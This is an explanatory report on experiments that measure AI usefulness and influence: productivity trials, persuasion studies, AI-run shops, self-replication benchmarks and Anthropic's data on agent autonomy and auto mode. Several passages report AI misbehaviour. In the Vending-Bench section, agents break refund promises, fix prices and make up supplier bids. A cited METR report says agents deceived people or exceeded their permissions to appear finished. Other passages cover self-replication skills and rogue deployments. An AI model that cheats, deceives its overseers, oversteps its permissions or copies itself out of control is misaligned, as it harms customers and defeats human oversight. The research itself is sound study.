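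METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published results covering more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time per task (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, notes that people have nevertheless cited the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

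METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers declined to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Using AI cuts her total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If she keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

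METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a re-analysis of the data, is consistent with this. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The effect might be larger still on the tasks they held back, but its size can't be determined from the submitted tasks.

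Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, the average time without AI is too low, which understates the speedup. Developers also often worked on something else while an agent was running. Counting the whole wait as working time would understate the speedup, while leaving out time spent supervising the agent would overstate it.

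A developer who refuses to work without AI clearly thinks it is useful, but her refusal is weak evidence that she works faster with it. The developers in the first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A developer may also refuse because working without AI has become unpleasant. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Less tiring work is a benefit that a trial measuring only time would miss. METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 may also have contributed to the refusals.

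The two trials are also hard to compare because developers who have relied on agents for a year may have become slower without them. This would raise the measured uplift even if the tools had not improved, just as usefulness rose in the delegation model when the employees got out of practice. METR believes, from talking to participants, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

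METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. It could also assign developers to use AI on all of their tasks or on none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to join, since half would have to give up AI completely.

METR (2026) has also tried a less resource-intensive method without random assignment. It used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent, how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. The researcher who ran the analysis considers these figures a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. People also choose which tasks to give an agent, which can bias the estimates in a way that random assignment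 was meant to prevent.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

Some trials also test the AI alone, which shows how much of its ability people can put to use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in Britain written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had already agreed on the right answers.

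Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most controls meant an internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |
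| Controls | about 47% | no significant difference from people using a model |

The 47% is an estimate. Bean and colleagues report that the controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times the model users' odds. If a third of the model users' answers named one, about 47% of the controls' answers did.

Much of the models' ability did not carry over to conversations with users. In more than half of the conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. When people described the symptoms themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. Even when a model did mention one, users often left it out of their final answer. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie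 down in a dark room.

The fall from 95% to about a third overstates the problem, because an answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favored longer lists. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, while users listed 1.3 in their final answers. The conditions users listed were slightly more likely to be relevant than those the models suggested (39% against 34%). The choice of action matters more to a patient, and the gap there is much smaller, partly because the models alone chose the wrong action almost half the time.

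Even so, the trial gives good evidence that these models did not help people make better decisions. Tests without human users would not have predicted this. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well their users did, and tests in which another model played the patient gave better results than tests with people. But the participants were not ill, and the models were old by the time the study appeared in February 2026. A newer model that asked about missing symptoms might do better.

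### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, looked for uplift in skills that people could misuse. Uplift for a malicious user endangers everyone else, but researchers can measure it in the same way. The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time.

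Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models had done well on biology benchmarks, but they did not measurably help people complete the whole sequence.

With so few successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a gain. People with models were 0.79 times as likely to complete the sequence, but the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate.

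Hong and colleagues therefore combined results from all the tasks. They estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the data are consistent with either.

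Unlike METR's developers, the people with models became less convinced over time that the models were helping, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped them. Perhaps people notice failure more easily in a laboratory, where an experiment visibly doesn't work, than in programming, where a task merely takes longer than it should.

### Trials with lawyers and law students

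Legal work has produced more positive results. The economist David Autor and six Google researchers ran a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. According to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, independent attorneys scored the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Drafts by lawyers with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.38 would move a draft from the 50th percentile to about the 65th.

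The time savings were small. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* reports that lawyers estimated they saved about ten minutes on a 112-minute task in the first test, but the saving at 90 days was not statistically conclusive. The tool was useful mainly because it improved the work, so measuring only time would have missed most of its value.

Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports a trial in which, after 90 days, all the patent lawyers reviewed a patent draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had used AI showed better judgment than senior lawyers who hadn't, by 0.45 standard deviations according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper. Junior lawyers who had used AI showed no average gain.

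The finding about junior lawyers is very uncertain. Only 24 of them did the review, including seven controls. With groups that small, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a gain as large as the senior lawyers'. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the trial. Google paid for it and supplied the tool.

La Gaceta also describes trials with law students. In one, students with AI were 50% to 130% more productive on five of six tasks. These figures combine quality and speed, so they don't measure time saved alone. In another, highlighting passages of a legal complaint cut the time for a task by 30% with no detectable loss of quality, while automatic summaries alone didn't help. How developers present a model's output can therefore greatly affect how useful it is.

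A trial at the University of Minnesota found that students who used AI for a first summary of the law produced better work in less time and later, working without help, did better than the control group. Midwest Frontier AI points out that the control group also used AI, as a final editor. The trial therefore compares two ways of using AI, and can't show whether students would have learned more with no AI at all.

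### Speed, tasks and organizations

Trials are slow compared with AI development. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it six months later. The Minnesota trial, published in April 2026, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since time horizons have been doubling every few months, many users may have replaced the models a careful trial tested by the time it is published. The trial can still reveal problems that outlast a model, such as people's difficulty judging how much time they save.

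A trial also covers only the tasks that its designers or participants chose. In its first trial, METR asked for tasks of up to two hours and left out meetings, planning and other non-programming work. AI may change which tasks people do. With an agent, a researcher might build a data dashboard that she would never have built by hand. Comparing times would credit the AI with the many hours she would have needed, although the dashboard may be worth very little. METR (2026) notes that measuring value and measuring speed can give different results in such cases, and tried to measure value in its survey of 349 technical workers.

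Learning about whole organizations is even harder. Empirical Economics of AI, a research index, lists a trial that gave some of 7,137 workers at 66 firms access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Those with access saved about two hours a week on email, but their mix of tasks didn't detectably change. The trial gave the tool to individuals in firms that otherwise worked as before, so it can't show what would happen if a firm reorganized its work around AI.

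Colleagues can also affect each other's results. Suppose a company has two equal teams of developers, each submitting 50 changes a week, and its reviewers can approve 100 a week. One team gets AI and submits 75. The reviewers now receive 125 changes and approve the same share from each team, 60 from the team with AI and 40 from the other. A trial comparing the teams would find that AI raised output by 50%, but the company still completes 100 changes a week.

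Comparing whole organizations avoids this mistake. La Gaceta describes a study of 1,559 judges in Pakistan, which estimated that a district where one judge in five received an AI system and training would resolve about 1,848 more cases a year than a district where no judges took part. The study found no increase in appeals per case. The estimate can include effects on judges who didn't get the AI, but it doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of the training. A similar trial with companies would need dozens of them to let chance decide whether they could use AI, and METR has already had trouble finding individual developers who will agree to that for half their tasks.

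## Experiments on persuasion and on gaining resources

Randomized trials can measure influence as well as usefulness. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk with an AI system or a human persuader and compare how much their opinions change. In other experiments, researchers give an agent a shop and some money and track how much it earns.

An experiment on persuasion or on gaining resources may record whether a system changes someone's belief or action in one encounter, whether it gains money, computing power or access, or whether it keeps what it gained. A street fundraiser who persuades a passer-by to give £10 to a charity has changed what he does, but she can't spend the money. Even if she could, it would bring her little lasting influence unless she could keep raising more. Success in one conversation is therefore only weak evidence of a capacity to acquire influence.

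### Conversations with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The conversations meant to persuade typically took 14 minutes.

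The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

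| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points on the agreement scale. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

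For the coaching, debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. (The 4.1 in the last row compares them with AI conversations from the same experiment. On that basis, the gap before coaching was 6.0.)

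The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI therefore seems to win by supplying more information in the same conversation, and not by understanding people better. The rules may also have exaggerated its lead, since people couldn't type while they waited for a reply or paste in prepared text, which a real campaign could give its staff.

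None of this required much autonomy. The debaters picked the issues and the positions to argue for, the researchers supplied the strategy and the audience, and the model wrote at most ten replies. A system that has no tools and can't finish a long task could do the same. Its influence could therefore grow a great deal even if its time horizon and what people let it do unsupervised stayed the same.

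The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

The AI was more than three times as effective, but this ratio is much less certain than the gap of 14.7 pence. The canvassers' effect could plausibly be as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6 pence. If the gap stayed the same, the AI's effect would be about 11 times theirs at the low end and 2.3 times at the high end. The sums were also tiny, and participants were giving away money they had only just received, so the result may not apply to monthly donations from a salary.

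The model changed what people did but gained none of this money, which went to the charity. A company that used such a system to raise funds for itself would gain the resources. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could also go to the developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for.

### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier and larger study of what makes a model persuasive. The researchers had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a language model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

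Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. The later stages of training mattered more, with a difference of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people worry about, added less than one point.

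The team also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised a small open model's persuasiveness from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the older version of GPT-4o. So somebody without much computing power could build a highly persuasive system, and a model's general ability may be a poor guide to how persuasive it is.

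Most of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The instruction to use facts also reduced the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o and, in one of the experiments, from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5.

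In the most persuasive setups, a model made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all setups, the average was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. A participant in one of the most persuasive setups would therefore hear about 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. Whether they end up better informed depends on which claims they remember and what they would have heard otherwise.

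The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model asked for a lot of facts runs out of good ones. More persuasive models also aren't always less accurate. Among models the team had trained in the same way for ordinary conversation, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

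Listeners can't be relied on to notice inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Jacovi and colleagues would call such trust unwarranted, because it hardly depends on the quality of what people are trusting. A system can therefore become more influential and less trustworthy as a source of information without the people it persuades noticing.

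### What lasts outside the experiment

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, asking 2,782 of their participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

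A single 14-minute text conversation can still have an effect months later, but most of the effect disappears. The AI's advantage over people shrank to 1.5 points. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and repeated conversations might maintain or increase the effect, but these experiments didn't test repetition over months.

The other doubt is whether people would have these conversations without being paid. There is some sign that they might, since participants in the 2025 study could collect their fee after two exchanges but on average continued for seven. However, they had already agreed to take part in a survey, so they may have been more willing to talk than a voter at home would be.

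For mass persuasion, the number of people a system reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose a campaign contacts 100,000 people and 2% of them have the full conversation. If each of those people moves by 12.9 points, the average shift across everyone contacted is about 0.26 points on the day and 0.04 several months later. An advertisement that moved everyone by half a point would have a larger effect on the day.

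A system's reach depends on its access to people, which the experimenters supplied. Outside a study, a system has to get past spam filters, identity checks and people's lack of interest. It also competes with friends, doctors and others the listener already trusts, whereas everyone doing the persuading in these experiments was a stranger. On the other hand, someone who talks to the same chatbot every day may trust it more than they would trust a stranger. People might also resist arguments they know come from an AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling messages as AI-generated hasn't reduced their effect in earlier research.

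### Agents that run a shop

An agent that runs a business could gain resources directly. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop, called Project Vend, had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, and people restocked the shop. Anthropic called it a preliminary test of AI's ability to "manage and acquire economic resources."

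The agent lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and customers easily talked it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models, machines in New York and London, and far fewer weeks in which the business lost money. It's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic also gave the agent better software for tracking customers and costs, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds. Customers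 had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the business might have improved somewhat even with the old agent.

Profit also overstates what the agent did alone. People delivered the goods and rescued it from awkward situations with customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) mentions a fee for help with ordering and restocking, but that fee may not cover everyone's time. A shop that makes $100 a week with five extra hours of unpaid help from someone who earns $20 an hour would make nothing if it paid for that help. Anthropic also gave the agent no way to pay suppliers, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. The agent made more decisions than a chatbot does, but its granted autonomy was still quite limited.

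The agent was especially bad at keeping what it had. In the second phase, one employee convinced it, without any evidence, that a large group of colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and it announced that a member of staff had won the job. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. Futurism reported that this agent started with $1,000 and ruined itself financially by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. In these cases, people persuaded the agent, and an agent that anyone can talk out of its money won't build up much influence, even if it earns well.

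Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business. In the current version, described by the research institute Epoch AI in *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports a record of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but it describes the simulation as competitive, so the conditions may have differed. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, more than five times the record.

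Some of this money came from misconduct. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay it. When several agents competed in one market, it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. Claude Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers. The final balance therefore measures willingness to cheat as well as business skill. If two equally skilled agents each owe $500 in refunds and only one pays, the honest agent finishes $500 behind.

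Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. It still joined price cartels, but less often. Honesty probably explains part of the lower score, but it may not explain all of it, because the model also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test unrelated to running a business. A buyer who compared the models only by their earnings would rank the more trustworthy one lower.

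A simulated year also can't show whether the gains would last, because a real shop that refuses refunds may lose customers, and one that fixes prices with competitors may be taken to court.

Andon Labs later moved on to real shops, opening Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026 with an agent called Luna in charge. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed people and hired staff, but also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. *When an AI agent opens a new store*, a retail newsletter's summary of news reports, put the shop's early revenue at only $2,000. One of the founders said that Luna could do each necessary task but might lack something more strategic.

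A few weeks is too short to judge a new shop. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that by June the original experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafés. The newsroom agent had controlled $1,000, and Luna controlled a hundred times as much because the owners gave it the money. This is a large increase in the influence agents held, but it is no evidence that they had become better at acquiring influence.

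### Component skills for self-replication

An agent could also try to gain computing power and keep it by copying itself to other machines. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* benchmark tests the skills this would require: obtaining resources, copying a model out of its developer's systems, running it on new computers and staying there. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

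The tests take place in controlled, simplified environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's caveat that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions." The institute's *5 key findings*, a summary of the report, adds that the best models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves to new machines and keep access to those machines. The institute's researchers also say that even a perfect score wouldn't mean a model could replicate itself in reality or would try to.

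An average score can make the whole process look much easier than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds at four stages 90%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four is only about 7%. If its weakest skill is keeping access, the agent might often gain access but rarely keep it. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so newer models may have improved at the later stages.

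The institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves, although theories of power-seeking suggest that a capable model might have a reason to.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, usefully separates these questions. METR examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (which harmful actions an agent could take), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards), which correspond roughly to capability, propensity and access.

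The same division shows how much the experimenters supplied in the other tests:

| Experiment | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion experiments | Tested in one conversation | Supplied by instructions | Supplied by paid participants |
| Project Vend | Tested with human help | Goal supplied by instructions | A real shop, with people controlling purchases |
| Vending-Bench | Tested in a simulation | Goal supplied, but the agent could choose to cheat | Supplied by the simulation |
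| Self-replication tests | Tested one skill at a time | Supplied by instructions | Supplied by simplified environments |

These experiments mainly provide evidence about means. Vending-Bench also provides some evidence about propensity, because nobody told the agents to lie to customers. But an agent that lies to meet an assigned target may not seek money for any other purpose.

METR concluded overall that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. This is a judgment about what could have happened. It depends partly on information from the companies, which could withdraw from the exercise without explanation before approving the use of their non-public information.

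According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that is only trying to finish a task may pick up extra access, but it has no obvious reason to keep it afterwards. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment, and relied more on incidents that companies had reported and on cheating in its own tests.

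## Records of how agents are used

In most of the experiments on influence, researchers decided what the agent could do. In ordinary use, that depends on the user, the product's default settings and the agent itself, which may stop to ask a question. Companies that run agents keep records of this, and researchers can use them to work out how much autonomy people grant and how much agents exercise. Tests of agents working alone don't measure either.

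### How long agents run

The most detailed public study of such records is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Some of its data come from Claude Code, a coding agent whose sessions Anthropic can follow in full. The rest is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending an email) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The tool calls cover more kinds of work, but Anthropic can't link them into sessions. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the data, and the researchers checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

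In Claude Code, a turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the increase was limited to roughly the longest 1% of turns.

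The 99.9th percentile can rise even if nobody lets the agent run longer than before. Suppose 2% of ambitious users' turns last over 25 minutes, 1% last over 45, and nobody else's last over 25. If ambitious users account for 5% of all turns, the 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes. If their share grows to 10%, the percentile rises to 45 minutes.

Between January and mid-February, the user base doubled and the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that the newcomers used the agent differently, and that people went back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. According to Latent Space's newsletter commentary *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, the longest turns grew longer again when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

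Because turn length measures elapsed time, a faster model scores lower for the same work, and a stuck agent scores higher the longer it goes unnoticed. In 17% of the interruptions that Anthropic classified, the user stepped in because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

### Whether models could handle more autonomy

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily, when they should have jumped with each new model if capability alone determined their length. But Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and people may take weeks to learn what tasks they can give a new model, so a jump in capability could look gradual. The steady rise suggests that something besides capability was changing, but it doesn't show how well the agents would have done with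 more autonomy.

Data from Anthropic's staff are more informative because they cover results as well as autonomy. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models also improved during those months, so the staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct. In that case, autonomy only kept pace with capability.

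Anthropic also contrasts its longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though it warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The five-hour horizon is also for a 50% success rate, and the horizon was only about half a minute at the success rate where the firm in the delegation model would stop reviewing. How much autonomy a model can "handle" depends on the consequences of its failures, and many users may have had good reason to limit its autonomy.

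A direct test would randomly give some users more permissive settings and compare the finished work, including any damage. If the results were just as good, there would be an overhang.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic thinks newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which would still be a form of supervision.

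Experienced users may instead interrupt more turns because their turns contain more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about 12. At those lengths, interrupting 5% of novices' turns would stop the agent at about 1% of its actions, and interrupting 9% of experts' turns would stop it at about 0.8%. The comparison is rough because the June study rated how well people understood their task, not how many sessions they had completed. But it suggests that experienced users may not be watching each action any more closely.

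The rise in automatic approval may also reflect who keeps using the product. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was averaging about five a day. Suppose 80% of new users are casual and approve automatically in 15% of sessions, while the other 20% are heavy users who do so in 40%. The average for new users is 20%. If only the heavy users ever reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 40%, even though nobody has changed their habits or come to trust the agent more. Some people may also have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to find the setting.

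The June study also found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. A user may reasonably let an agent summarize data without approval but still want to approve its changes to a live website.

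Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls by agents its customers had built, and that only 0.8% of the calls were irreversible. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). These figures probably overstate human involvement, because Claude sometimes detected it where there was none. The 0.8% understates how many jobs include an irreversible step. If every job an agent does consists of 200 reversible file edits and one irreversible email to a customer, only 0.5% of its actions are irreversible even though every job includes one.

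### Approval from habit and approval from evidence

Even if people trust agents more as they gain experience, their trust is warranted only if it rests on evidence. By the clean-record calculation, a user who has completed 750 sessions without an accident can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.4% of such sessions end in one. At five sessions a day, that could still mean about one accident every 50 days. She also needs to have checked the results, since otherwise she could have missed an accident.

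In August 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Code would no longer ask the user for every approval by default on most individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the replacement, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

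Anthropic's case for the change starts from the finding that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but careful users could also have a high approval rate. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a user who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%. Refusing 3% of prompts can also amount to a lot of supervision. In a run with 40 prompts, a user with a 3% chance of refusing each one has about a 70% chance of refusing at least one.

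To separate habit from evidence, somebody has to change what people are approving and see whether their answers change. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals give the full breakdown:

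| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is strong evidence that these testers, at least, were approving commands out of habit. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully than someone in a test environment, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

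The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks safe ones. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At the company Gusto, auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but that figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

People review plans more closely than single actions, and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This fits the June study, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. If users still review plans, removing the prompts for single actions may therefore reduce supervision less than it seems to. But people often reject a plan because they want something else, and a plan they approve can still lead to a dangerous command that wasn't in it.

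Auto mode changes little in practice for users who approved everything without looking. It reduces the agent's autonomy for users who switch from a mode that skips permission prompts, because auto mode adds a check. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in that mode.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't show which mode is safer overall, because the two kinds of session may be flagged at different rates. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Users also chose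 their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

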